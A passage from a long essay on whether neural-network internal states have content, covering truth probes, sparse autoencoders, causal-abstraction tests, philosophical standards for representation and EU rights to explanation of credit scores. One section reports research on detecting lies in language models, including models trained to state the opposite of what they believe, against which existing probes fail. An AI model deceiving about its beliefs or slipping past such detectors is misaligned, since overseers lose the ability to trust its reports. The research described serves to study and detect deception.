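Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a probe on sentences that they had labelled true or false. Collin Burns and colleagues used no labels and looked for a way of reading the activations that gave opposite truth values to a sentence and its negation. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested both methods and found that they failed to generalise "in very basic ways". They used LLaMA 30b, according to a shorter version of the paper, *Still No Lie Detector for LLMs*. In the best-known failure, a probe that had learned to distinguish sentences like "Paris is in France" from sentences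 like "Paris is in Japan" could misclassify negated sentences like "Paris is not in Japan".

*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) offers an explanation of why a probe for truth can fail on negated statements. It reports that true and false statements separate along two dimensions of the activations, so a probe that finds only one direction may have found the wrong one. Suppose, as a toy example, that a network stores two numbers for each sentence. The number *a* is +1 if the sentence is true and −1 if it is false. The number *b* equals *a* for ordinary sentences but has the opposite sign for negated ones. Because *a* and *b* are equal on ordinary sentences, a probe trained only on those might learn *a* + 2*b*, with a positive total meaning "true". "Paris is in France" then scores 3 and "Paris is in Japan" scores −3, both correct. But "Paris is not in Japan", which is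 true, scores 1 − 2 = −1, and the probe gets every other negated sentence wrong too.

The remedy is to train on both kinds of sentence. *Truth is Universal* reports that a probe designed around the two dimensions was 94% accurate on simple statements and 95% accurate on more complex lies. There is also evidence from interventions. A summary by IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, describes experiments in which researchers changed a model's activations and caused it to treat false statements as true and true ones as false.

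So the problem with negation could be fixed. But Levinstein and Herrmann also argued that such probes would probably fail for conceptual reasons, even if language models have beliefs. One difficulty is that most true sentences in a training set are also widely believed, and people who believe a sentence usually reject its negation. A state that meant "people generally believe this" would therefore take opposite values for a sentence and its negation, as Burns and colleagues required, and would also pass most tests with labelled facts. To distinguish it from a state that tracks truth, researchers have to include false sentences that most people believe.

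Researchers have recently tried to separate truth from things that usually go with it. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, including Bürger, told three models to play characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. They then tried eight existing probes on 8,916 of the models' answers. Many of the probes failed, especially at telling correct from incorrect answers given by the same character. A probe that had only learned to detect role-play would fail in this way, because the role-play is the same in both cases.

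In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to say the opposite of what they believed, using their written reasoning to check what they believed. Probes work when researchers prompt models to lie, and across 31 models they worked better on more capable ones. Their performance fell sharply on the 13 specially trained models. A method that used only the models' written reasoning reached an accuracy of 0.82, though partly because Cooney had chosen beliefs that appeared in that reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

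The earlier probes sorted ordinary statements well, so they had detected something. But "true" described the labels on the training sentences better than it described whatever the probes had detected.

### Features from an untrained network

A probe can detect only what someone trains it to detect. Sparse autoencoders are supposed to avoid this limit. They are also meant to separate the features whose overlap Gorton and Lewis blame for adversarial examples. A sparse autoencoder converts each list of activations into a much longer list that is almost all zeros, from which it can rebuild the original. In one common design, the new list is 64 times as long, and only 32 entries are nonzero at a time. If one entry is nonzero mainly when the text is about debts, researchers may call it a debt feature.

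Because there are tens of thousands of entries, people use a language model to label them. It reads passages that activate an entry and writes a description. Then a language model reads the description and new passages with marked words, and judges whether those words activate the entry. If it is usually right, the description gets a high score.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this procedure to untrained networks. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the trained weights with random numbers. In many settings, the descriptions scored about as well as they did for the trained models. As a further check, they gave each word new random numbers every time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance.

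That check suggests that features can score well by responding to single words. A network with random weights still turns the same word into the same numbers, so an autoencoder can find a feature that responds to "mortgage", and "the word *mortgage*" describes it accurately. Heap and colleagues confirmed that most features of the random networks responded to one word or a few. Features of the trained networks responded to a wider range of words in later layers, as one would expect if they stood for something more abstract.

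Heap and colleagues argue that the scores don't show whether training produced a feature, and they recommend that researchers routinely compare their results with those from random networks. They don't claim that autoencoders find nothing in trained networks. The gap between trained and random networks was clearer in their smaller models, and they cite an earlier study of chess-playing networks in which the trained ones gave much better features.

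Theories of content also disagree about the random networks. On the crudest causal theory, the "mortgage" entry means *mortgage* because mentions of mortgages in the text activate it, but on a teleosemantic theory it means nothing, because neither training nor anything else has given it a function. The description of the entry is accurate on both theories, so an accurate description can't show that a feature has content.

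Joshi and colleagues also point out that many different sets of features can rebuild the same activations equally well. If one set has a feature for speech and another for music, an equally good set may have two features that each mix speech and music. Choosing the set with clean labels means relying on what people find easy to name, unless other evidence shows that the network itself keeps speech and music apart.

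### When any network fits any algorithm

Interventions seem to offer what is missing, because they test what a state does. In a common version, researchers first guess the steps a network takes to solve a task. For example, the sentence "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" should continue with "Juana". The network might detect whether the first or the second name is repeated, and then output the other. To test this, researchers also run the network on a sentence that repeats the first name. From that run, they copy the part of the activations that supposedly stores which name is repeated, and insert it into the run on the original sentence. If the guess is right, the answer should switch to "Kristi".

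Researchers need to know which part of the network's internal state to copy. The fact may be spread over many activations, so they first train a reversible function, called an alignment map, that rewrites the activations so that one group of numbers stores the fact. The map is usually linear. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be any reversible function, then for any algorithm that solves the task, there is a map on which the network passes every test of this kind perfectly, so passing is no evidence that the network uses that algorithm.

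The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that no layer loses any information about the input, that every layer has states that lead to each possible output, that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order, and that the network solves the task. Most of these assumptions are roughly true of large language models. If each sentence produces distinct activations, a map can in effect identify the sentence from them and supply whatever value the algorithm needs at that point. The map then does the computation instead of the network, as happens with an overly powerful probe.

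In experiments that went further than the proof, Sutter and colleagues trained maps for the task with two names and matched the algorithm perfectly to randomly initialised Pythia models. They also matched it to small trained models that had never learned the task. The interventions seemed to show how these networks did the task, even though none of them could do it.

When Sutter and colleagues tested the maps on names that had not appeared in their training sentences, the match broke down. A map that works only for names from its training sentences, such as Juana and Kristi, has memorised cases rather than found anything general in the network. With a linear map, the match improved over the course of training roughly as the network's own performance did. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds that no pretrained large language model is known to store a causally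 important variable non-linearly, though small networks trained on artificial tasks have done so.

These are good practical reasons to insist on simple maps and new test cases, but they don't amount to a theory. Sutter and colleagues admit this. They lean towards the view that networks store information linearly but say they can't justify it formally, and even their linear maps sometimes did better at the task than the network did.

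The Othello results hold up fairly well against the criticism. The non-linear probes failed on an untrained network, the edits worked on boards unlike any in training, and Nanda and colleagues later found a linear code that worked as well. The criticism does show that the case for reading the code as "mine" rather than "black" depends heavily on simplicity, because either reading could pass if the map were unrestricted.

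### Concepts that chess players lacked

In all these experiments, people supplied the labels. In a 2023 study, Lisa Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, for concepts that people had no labels for. They looked in its activations for patterns connected with its choice of moves, and kept those that seemed to be missing from human games and that another network could learn from examples. They then gave four leading grandmasters positions that illustrated these concepts. After studying AlphaZero's moves in some of the positions, the grandmasters did better on others they had not seen.

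This is a stricter test of an interpretation than a high score from a language model, because the grandmasters had to use what they had learned. It also suggests that people may be able to learn some of the contents that Cappelen and Dever call alien. Joshi and colleagues count this work among the remarkable successes of interpretability, but they warn that methods that work in practice may fail in new conditions if nobody knows exactly what those methods have identified.

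Four grandmasters is a small group, and people often get better at a kind of puzzle just by practising it. Even if the improvement came from AlphaZero's examples, the grandmasters may not have learned the concept that the program uses. Suppose a pattern in AlphaZero's activations marks positions where giving up a pawn for more space is a good move. A grandmaster might instead learn from the examples to give up pawns when the opponent's king is short of squares, and still find many of the same moves. A better test would be to have her sort several hundred new positions by the concept as she understands it, then compare her sorting with the program's activations. If they agreed even on positions where other grandmasters saw nothing special, she would probably have learned what the activations track, whether or not she could put it into words.

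### Which rivals remain

How far these experiments narrow the choice depends on which contents are being compared. Suppose engineers at Lucie's bank find a state in their network that lowers the scores of customers who have missed payments. The state might stand for missed payments, or for living in a street where many people miss them. The two usually go together, but the engineers can write test files for customers who pay on time in such streets and for customers who miss payments in other streets, and see which files activate the state. They can then run the network on Lucie's file with the state switched off. If the state responds to the street, and switching it off raises her score from 550 to 640, they have learned that her postcode counted against her, which they could not have learned from the network's training and use alone.

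The engineers could make this comparison because they had thought of both possibilities. Li and colleagues looked for black and white discs, which is how anyone watching a game would describe it, and their probes and edits worked so well that nothing in the results pointed to a better description. An experiment can support one proposed content over another, but it can't rule out a better one that nobody has proposed yet.

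Some disputes would remain even if the engineers had considered every possibility. Suppose another state, close to the output, signals "high" for the reliable tenants whom the assessors marked down unfairly. The engineers could agree on every activation and the effect of every edit, and still disagree about whether the state represents risk wrongly or the assessors' opinion correctly. More probing wouldn't settle this, because they disagree about what should count as a mistake.

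## Standards proposed for attributing content to internal states

The engineers need a rule for what counts as a mistake before they can settle whether the network is wrong about the reliable tenants or right about what the assessors thought of them. Since 2023 several philosophers have proposed such rules, usually as lists of conditions that an internal state must meet before anyone should say it represents something. Most of the lists require the state to carry information about what it supposedly represents, and the network to use that information. The lists differ on what makes error possible and on whether the network's history matters.

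### Information, use and error

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, wanted criteria that engineers could test. In one of her examples, BERT, a language model from 2018, judges whether sentences are grammatical and wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". One suggested explanation is that it took "waltzes" for a verb. This can be true only if something in BERT represents parts of speech and misrepresented "waltzes" as a verb.

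On Harding's account, a pattern of activations represents a property of the inputs, such as a word's part of speech, if the pattern carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. She sees these criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not a complete definition. She adopts them because we talk about representations to explain what a system does. If the language model BERT uses information about parts of speech, that helps to explain why it usually judges sentences correctly, and a misrepresentation can explain why it sometimes makes mistakes.

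Her test for information is a probe that works on new inputs. The information that the activations *h* carry about a property *Z* is

I(*Z*; *h*) = H(*Z*) − H(*Z* | *h*),

where H(*Z*) is our uncertainty about the property before we see the activations and H(*Z* | *h*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected log loss can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty. If a word is equally likely to be a noun or a verb, H(*Z*) is 1 bit, so a probe with an expected loss of 0.1 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.9 bits.

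To test whether a model uses information about a property, researchers change its activations so that probes' predictions about that property become less certain, while predictions about other properties stay much the same. If the model uses the information, its output should then get worse in a way that fits the property. Suppose a model continues "The man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If the change removed information about whether the subject is singular, the split should move towards 50–50. If the model instead switches to "was" and "were", still at 99% to 1%, the change probably disturbed something else.

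To test for error, researchers push the activations for "waltzes" the other way, towards *noun*. If BERT then gives the sentence a higher chance of being grammatical, the original state misrepresented the word, provided that it carried information about parts of speech.

All of this depends on the task, which Harding defines as a set of inputs and a measure of how good the outputs are. Suppose the engineers push the state for the reliable tenants from "high" towards "low". This makes the outputs worse if the task is to match the assessors' labels, which means the state was accurate, but better if the task is to predict repayment, which means it was a misrepresentation. The engineers now know what they disagree about, but they still have to choose the task, because Harding simply stipulates it.

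*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that making representation relative to a task sacrifices too much generality. It also drops the criterion about misrepresentation, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. A definition may not need that criterion, but Harding's test for error is still useful, because a probe and a test for use can show that BERT generally relies on parts of speech without showing that this reliance caused its mistake about the waltzes.

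### What would make a state a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein, who had earlier found that truth probes fail on negated sentences, propose a standard for belief in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024). One common way to find out what a person believes is to offer her either a dollar if it rains tomorrow or a dollar if the home team wins. Her choice shows which she thinks more likely. A language model can't receive the dollar and may have no preference for money, but researchers can read and change every number inside it. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that researchers should therefore look for an internal state that marks sentences as true or false and helps determine what the model writes. They set four requirements, each of which a state can meet to varying degrees.

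Accuracy requires the state to be right about most sentences on subjects the model has had ample opportunity to learn. If true beliefs don't help explain why the model does well, there is little point in attributing beliefs to it. The test sentences have to be about simple, settled matters, just as someone interpreting a stranger's language would start with words for things like the chairs in the room. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable given the training text, since a trainer could fill that text with falsehoods. They rejected this because reasonableness is harder to test and explains success less well.

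Coherence requires the state to represent a sentence and its negation as opposites, to stay consistent when sentences are combined, and to assign the same truth value to "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup". Otherwise we couldn't say what the model believed. Researchers can test for coherence even where they don't know the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a coherent state would still represent the two claims as opposites.

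Uniformity means that the same method of reading the state works for cities, numbers and every other subject. Researchers want this because they hope to learn what a model believes about subjects where they can't check the answer. There is some evidence that models lack uniformity. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false could differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein expect better methods to find more uniformity, and the probe that Bürger and colleagues built around two dimensions seems to be an example.

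The last requirement is use, meaning that the internal state must affect what the model does. Suppose someone is going out in the rain and asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers push the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards *false*, the model might recommend the newspaper. In general, though, what a belief leads a system to do depends on its aims, and a model that aimed to deceive people would also do better with true beliefs. It is therefore harder to test whether a model uses a belief than whether it uses a representation of grammar.

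A model that met all four requirements would give us good reason to say that it had beliefs. Failing them would be weaker evidence that it had none, since a person might remember cities and multiplication tables by quite different mechanisms in her brain and still have beliefs about both. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model that tracked truth in different ways for different subjects would have beliefs in some sense, but they think it would lack a single representation of truth that researchers could use.

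### Whole thoughts

Belief is a propositional attitude, an attitude towards something that can be true or false. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers should try to identify such attitudes and not just the concepts active in a network. A system with the concepts *kill* and *humans* active might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". The attitude matters as much as the proposition, since a lending system that believes some group is often denied loans is very different from one that has this as a goal.

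Chalmers proposes a long-term project called thought logging, which would list a system's most important attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might show a goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then a goal of making that move. The project is a version of David Lewis's 1974 problem of working out what a man called Karl believes, wants and means from all the physical facts about him. Although nobody has all the physical facts about a person, engineers have nearly all the computational facts about a network.

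Getting from those facts to attitudes requires a theory of content. Chalmers observes that most theories rely on information, which concerns a state's causes, or on use, which concerns its effects. Information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy. Use handles those better but often leaves several interpretations open, so philosophers increasingly combine the two. He thinks Harding's remaining criterion, the possibility of error, is a test that a theory of content must pass rather than something that determines content.

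Existing methods can find some propositions in a model's internal states. In one well-known experiment, researchers located the part of a language model most responsible for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and changed it so that the model answered "Rome". The model then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But when given "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "Eiffel Tower", which one would expect it to do if it believed the tower was there. Another group trained separate probes to detect names, countries, and which name went with which country. With these, they could read from the model's internal states that Greg lives in Italy. In both cases the researchers had chosen in advance what to look for, whereas a thought log would have to include thoughts that nobody had anticipated.

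### Connecting vectors with the world

Harding leaves aside the question of how anything inside a language model comes to be about the world at all. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, take it up. They adapt Harnad's symbol grounding problem to networks, which compute with vectors (lists of numbers) and not with symbols. They ask how those vectors could refer to things without borrowing their meaning from the people who interpret them. People use "grounding" for at least five different things:

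- Referential grounding connects a representation with something in the world. The word "Paris" and a map of Paris are both connected in this way with the city.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects a word with perception and movement, such as "football" with the sight of a pitch and the movement of kicking.
- Relational grounding connects words with other words, such as "bachelor" with "unmarried" and "male".
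- Communicative grounding is the work that speakers do to understand each other, for example by asking someone to repeat an unclear remark.
- Epistemic grounding connects words with a store of information, such as the medical rules in MYCIN, an early program for diagnosing infections.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding solves the grounding problem, because the other kinds of grounding connect representations with more representations. Harnad's own solution was sensorimotor grounding, but a stored image of a football also needs something to make it about footballs. Words like "and" are a partial exception, since their meaning may consist entirely of their inferential roles.

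Under one proposed standard, an internal state refers to something only if it carries information about that thing through a causal link, however indirect, and has persisted because carrying that information was useful. This history of selection is meant to explain error. For example, some cells in the visual cortex respond to edges, and certain drawings make them respond to the edges of a triangle that isn't there. The cells are then wrong, because natural selection favoured them for detecting real edges.

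Language models have a causal link to the world because people wrote the training text partly in response to events in it. The link is indirect, but so is most people's link to Peano or to enriched uranium. It is harder to show that a model has the right kind of history, because in pretraining, when it learns to predict text, it succeeds by matching the text whether or not the text is true.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument appeals to the tuning that developers do after a model's initial training. Judges compare two answers and choose the more accurate one, and training then makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the internal states that survive this process do so because they help produce true answers, so the function of these states is to track the facts, even if the model still makes mistakes.

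They argue more tentatively that pretraining can sometimes do the same, because there are far more descriptions than situations. Suppose a model has to predict sentences saying which country each of 1,000 cities is in, and each fact can be phrased in 50 ways. It could memorise 50,000 sentences, or it could store 1,000 facts and 50 phrasings. Training favours the second method, which stores less and requires states that track where the cities are. Their best example is the Othello network, which learned to track the board from lists of moves. They expect the argument to hold only in limited areas, such as games with fixed rules.

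Grindrod objects that tuning is a fairly marginal procedure, so it would be odd if it made the difference between meaning something and meaning nothing. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that meaning has little to do with how impressive a system is, since quite simple animals have states with content. This answers Grindrod, but the judges who choose between answers during tuning can be wrong, as could the assessors who labelled SmartCredit's training cases. If most of the judges think that Sydney is the capital of Australia, tuning will preserve the states that match their belief. These states could still be said to have the function of tracking the facts, because the developers told the judges to choose the more accurate answer, but then the function comes partly from the developers' purpose and not only from what the training rewarded.

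### Images and bodies

Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a model needs neither cameras nor a body to connect its words with the world, and that having them is not enough. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, connects words with images, but they doubt that its states are about the things in the pictures, because it only has to make the right match to succeed. This seems a little strict. If efficient prediction can favour states that track the board in Othello, efficient matching could favour states that track dogs, since a photograph of a dog and its caption have the dog in common.

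Coelho Mollo and Millière make a stronger case about robots. In a system called SayCan, a language model breaks instructions into steps that a robot can carry out, but nobody retrains the model on how well the robot does. The robot's successes and failures therefore can't give the model's states any new function. Developers trained RT-2, however, to control a robot, so training may have preserved some of its states because they helped the robot move things. In a 2026 post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière say the most interesting cases are now models of this kind, such as Google's Gemini Robotics.

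### One state for Paris

Suppose researchers find a state in a language model that is active when a passage is about the capital of France, and someone says it stands for Paris. The researchers give the model 1,000 short stories and ask which country each is set in. A probe on the state picks out the stories set in Paris almost perfectly. When the researchers remove the information the probe used, the model becomes unsure about those stories but still places the ones set in Rome in Italy. For one story set in Paris, Texas, the model answers "France". When the researchers push the state away from the French capital, the model answers "the United States". The state therefore meets all of Harding's criteria for this task.

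Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that we also need to know the state's history. If tuning for accuracy preserved the state because it helped the model give true answers about Paris, then the state is about the city. If the state comes from pretraining alone, its only function may be to help predict which words appear near "Paris", unless geography is one of the areas where learning to predict text is enough to make a state about the world.

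In one thought experiment, developers train one model with pretraining and tuning and another with pretraining only, and by coincidence the two end up with identical parameters. Harding's tests must give the same results for both, because every activation and the effect of every edit are the same. But if the Paris state gets its function from tuning, it is about the city in the first model and not in the second.

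Harding would not have to choose between the models, because her question is slightly different. The properties she discusses, such as being a passage about Paris, belong to inputs. She points out that even if we knew that models could represent the world, we would still need to find out which features of it they represented. Her tests are enough for engineers who want to fix the mistake about Texas. But someone who wants to know whether the state is about a city, and not just a kind of passage, needs a reason to prefer one description. The tests supply that reason only through an answer key written by people who already knew where Paris is.

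A bank that downloads a model can run Harding's tests on it, but if the developer has not published the tuning data, the bank can't get the information Coelho Mollo and Millière's standard requires.

### Swampman and the oven

In a machine version of Swampman, nobody trains the model, but its random starting numbers happen to be exactly those of a finished model. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that its states are not about anything, because it has no history that makes some of its outputs successes and others failures. Even a little tuning would start to change this, as Shea says of Swampman. Ordinary copies of a trained model don't raise the problem, because their numbers result from the original's training.

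Coelho Mollo and Millière are discussing content, not ability, so their verdict is less strange than it will sound to many people. A stone that happened to be shaped like a key might open a door without having the function of opening doors. Similarly, the system's directions to the Louvre would be just as useful, and researchers could predict its answers just as well by interpreting its states.

The comparison with evolution is harder to judge, because natural selection works on populations, while training changes one network step by step. The same difference was a problem for the attempt to explain predication by functions. On the most widely held theory of functions, however, a thing has a function if its effects explain why it is still there. Weights plausibly meet this condition, since training keeps those that reduce the error and changes those that don't. Harding adds that developers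 abandon unsuccessful models, which is a kind of selection among models. She also notes that pretraining and tuning have different objectives, and that it is unclear whether learning from examples in a prompt counts as selection. A single state might therefore have several histories, each suggesting a different function.

If training confers functions, it may confer them on too many systems. Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on Coelho Mollo and Millière's post, points out that engineers also tune simple controllers, such as one that might keep an oven at a set temperature. The internal states of such a controller also guide successful behaviour, so it isn't obvious why a language model's states should have content if the controller's don't. The best answer is probably that the controller's states do have content. Chalmers is willing to say that a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees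 and aims at 70. Neither he nor Coelho Mollo and Millière take this sort of content to show that a system understands anything. But if an oven's controller has such content, finding it in a language model tells us rather little about the model.

### What stays indeterminate

Information about any given property is also easy to find in a model's activations. Landau and Keren report a proof that the number of chance correlations between the two grows as models get larger. Those who proved this also corrected for it, and many of the similarities that others had found between large networks disappeared. Landau and Keren conclude that anyone who says what a network represents should identify which states carry the content, what those states contribute to the network's successes and failures, and what causal role they have. They doubt that it makes sense to assess content without reference to any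 task.

Specifying a state's task or function narrows down its possible contents, but often leaves more than one. The Paris state could be about the capital of France or about its largest city. Researchers could test which by writing stories in which the government has moved to Lyon. The same method could not show whether the state is about Paris or about passages about Paris, because any difference in the facts about the city reaches a text-only model as a difference in text. Only the state's history could support the claim that it is about the city, and the example of the judges who believe in Sydney shows that a history can be ambiguous too.

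Harding allows that if researchers can't change a state's information about one property without changing its information about another, it may be indeterminate which property the state represents. Coelho Mollo and Millière think traditional worries about determinacy are misguided once we treat theories of content as scientific explanations. They may be right that biologists can study frogs without deciding whether a frog's internal state means *fly* or *frog food*. But someone refused a loan by a machine-learning system has more reason to care what its states represent, since the refusal may be a mistake on one reading and not on the other.

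Assigning meanings more systematically doesn't help either. Giunti and Garavaglia (2026), in *From the Transformer to a Formal Semantics of Coordinated Transformations*, develop a formal semantics in which a vector refers to an object and each position in it stands for a property. They say that their system doesn't explain why a state has one content rather than another.

### Map users and mapmakers

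Even when we know what a state represents, we may not know what the network can do with it. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (Wu, 2026) describes two hypothetical systems with the same map of six places and the same method of finding routes. Both can answer any question about the map, including questions its maker never thought of. Both then receive reports of which of the 15 possible connections exist among six places in a new environment. One system makes a new map, while the other keeps using the old one. Questions about the old map could not have revealed this difference.

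Under Wu's standard, a claim about a capacity must specify which system has it, when, and with what inputs and resources. The choice of system matters because a network together with its training procedure can do things that the finished network can't. Wu applies this standard to Andrew Ng's reading of the Othello network as evidence that language models build models of the world. The network does represent the board and use that representation, but this doesn't show that it could work out the rules of an unfamiliar game. Similarly, a credit network with a state for missed payments might apply that state to thousands of new customers but be unable to learn about a new kind of risk after training.

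### Which part has the content

Specifying what the content belongs to is harder for agents, which combine one or more language models with stored notes, databases and programs they can run. In their 2026 post, Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether it belongs to the language model, the current state of the whole system, a planning module, or a repeated cycle of tool use. They suggest that different components may get their contents from different histories and roles.

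Suppose the bank's agent looks Lucie up in a database that wrongly lists two missed payments. The agent copies the entry into its notes, and the next day a fresh run of the language model reads them and recommends a refusal. The database entry is false because clerks keep the database to record what customers have paid. The note is also false if its job is to record facts about Lucie, but accurate if its job is to record what was in the database. The model's internal state might be about Lucie or only about the note. What "the agent" represented may therefore differ for each part, and the bank needs to know what each part represented to find out what to repair.

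*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* suggests a rough division in which questions about representation mainly concern the language model and questions about action concern the chatbot built on it. But it is unclear where an agent's notes fit in this division, as they carry information from one run to the next and help determine what the agent does.

Even a single network has several kinds of internal state that might carry content. Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, distinguishes what a network stores in its weights from what its activations represent while it is running. The weights might store "Paris is in France" even when no current activation concerns Paris. Mallory also thinks that distances between activations can represent relations between things, but only if the network has an operation that uses those distances. Many language models have one, because they compare activations to determine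 which earlier words matter.

### The 2021 remedy again

Like Cappelen and Dever's 2021 remedy, the newer standards depend on facts outside the system, including the task, the tuning and the people who wrote the training text. But they also require evidence from inside the system, which the earlier remedy allowed but made little use of.

Coelho Mollo and Millière now say that a good metasemantics for networks should distinguish content from mere correlation, explain how error is possible, identify which internal states carry content, and help predict what happens when researchers change those states. Anchoring by training was an attempt to meet the first two standards. It offered little on the other two because Cappelen and Dever were mainly concerned with outputs.

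The newer authors disagree about how much content depends on us. Cappelen and Dever preferred the theory that would give interpreters the most knowledge. Herrmann and Levinstein come fairly close to this by requiring a representation of truth to be useful to researchers, and Harding lets researchers choose the task. Coelho Mollo and Millière want meaning that would exist without any interpreter, which is why they rely so heavily on selection.

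Selection doesn't settle the case of the reliable tenants, however, because Coelho Mollo and Millière give no rule for weighing what the developers intended the network to do against what they trained it to do.

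## Reasons given for credit decisions and by reasoning models

Banks and courts can't wait for philosophers to agree on how to weigh developers' intentions against what they trained a network to do. European law already entitles many people to an explanation of an automated credit score. People who use language models often read the reasoning a model writes out before its answer to find out why it gave that answer. In both cases, people treat certain considerations, such as Lucie's missed payments, as the system's reasons, and this attribution of content can be wrong.

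### What a refused customer may ask

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. A person subject to such a decision may ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The regulation mentions an explanation of the decision only in its preamble, so scholars disagreed over whether people had a right to an explanation or only a limited right to be informed, as Górski (2026) recounts in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*.

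The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first had to settle who makes the decision. A German bank had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ because of her score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA had not refused her anything, and a bank may know little about how an agency calculates its scores, so a customer could have found nobody who both owed her an explanation and could give one. The CJEU's *Case C‑634/21* (2023) closed this gap. According to *SCHUFA case*, a summary by the law firm TLT, the ruling applies the GDPR's restriction to credit agencies when lenders rely heavily on their scores. Whether calculating a score counts as making a decision therefore depends on what the lender does with it. Cappelen and Dever use outside facts of this kind to explain what a score means.

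The law firm Arthur Cox notes in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* that the ruling left open what the "meaningful information" has to include. The CJEU answered this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile-phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. When she asked how it had reached this result, the agency said it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also gave her a score indicating that her credit standing was very good.

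A court in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what information the agency had to give CK. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The agency was also to hand over a year's worth of scores calculated by the same rule, so that she could check the information.

The CJEU held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Viennese court could, however, accept an explanation of how far a change in her data would have changed the result. If the agency thought an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to show them to the data-protection authority or a court, which would decide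 how much CK could see. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says that she should be able to understand which of her data the system used and how.

The court's objection to formulas resembles a scene in Cappelen and Dever, in which the bank lets Lucie watch the numbers pass through SmartCredit's layers until 550 comes out, and she understands no more than before. But the words "actually applied" matter more for the content problem, because they mean that an explanation can be false. Dun & Bradstreet had given CK intelligible information, but it didn't fit the assessment that had lost her the contract. The court said that the agency had to explain the difference.

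### The AI Act and Lucie's mortgage

The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to explanation. Under the current text, published in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person may ask the organisation that used a high-risk system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers most systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes credit scoring.

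The date this right takes effect is less clear. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) kept 2 August 2026 as the general starting date for the Act but postponed the main rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the amended timetable in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* doesn't postpone it, so the most natural reading is that it has applied since August 2026. However, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists the rules that classify systems as high-risk among those postponed. A lender could therefore argue that no credit-scoring system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027, and that Article 86 doesn't yet apply to any of them.

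Article 86 also doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the same right. Górski concludes that it therefore doesn't apply to credit scoring, because the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), on consumer credit, entitles borrowers to a clear explanation, a chance to give their own view, and a review. That is plausible for an ordinary loan, but the directive excludes credit secured by a mortgage, so it doesn't help Lucie. If SmartCredit's score effectively decided her application, she can rely on the GDPR. If a loan officer made up his own mind and the score was one thing he considered, the GDPR's right may not cover her. Article 86 could then matter, since it covers decisions that people make on the basis of a system's output.

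Article 86 does not make clear what she would be told. "The main elements of the decision" could mean the facts that lowered her score, or that her score was 550 and the bank requires 650.

### Whether influential inputs answer the question why

Lucie wants to know which considerations led to her score. Companies usually answer such questions by listing the inputs that most influenced the result, or by saying what change would have reversed it. In Górski's examples, an applicant is told that their age of 55 contributed 40% towards the rejection, or that the bank would have accepted someone aged 50 or younger.

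A list of this kind can be accurate and still leave out how the system works. Two banks might have systems that consider only whether a customer has missed payments and whether she lives in a postcode where many people have.

| Missed payments | Risky postcode | Score at bank A | Score at bank B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 700 | 700 |
| Yes | No | 625 | 700 |
| No | Yes | 625 | 700 |
| Yes | Yes | 550 | 550 |

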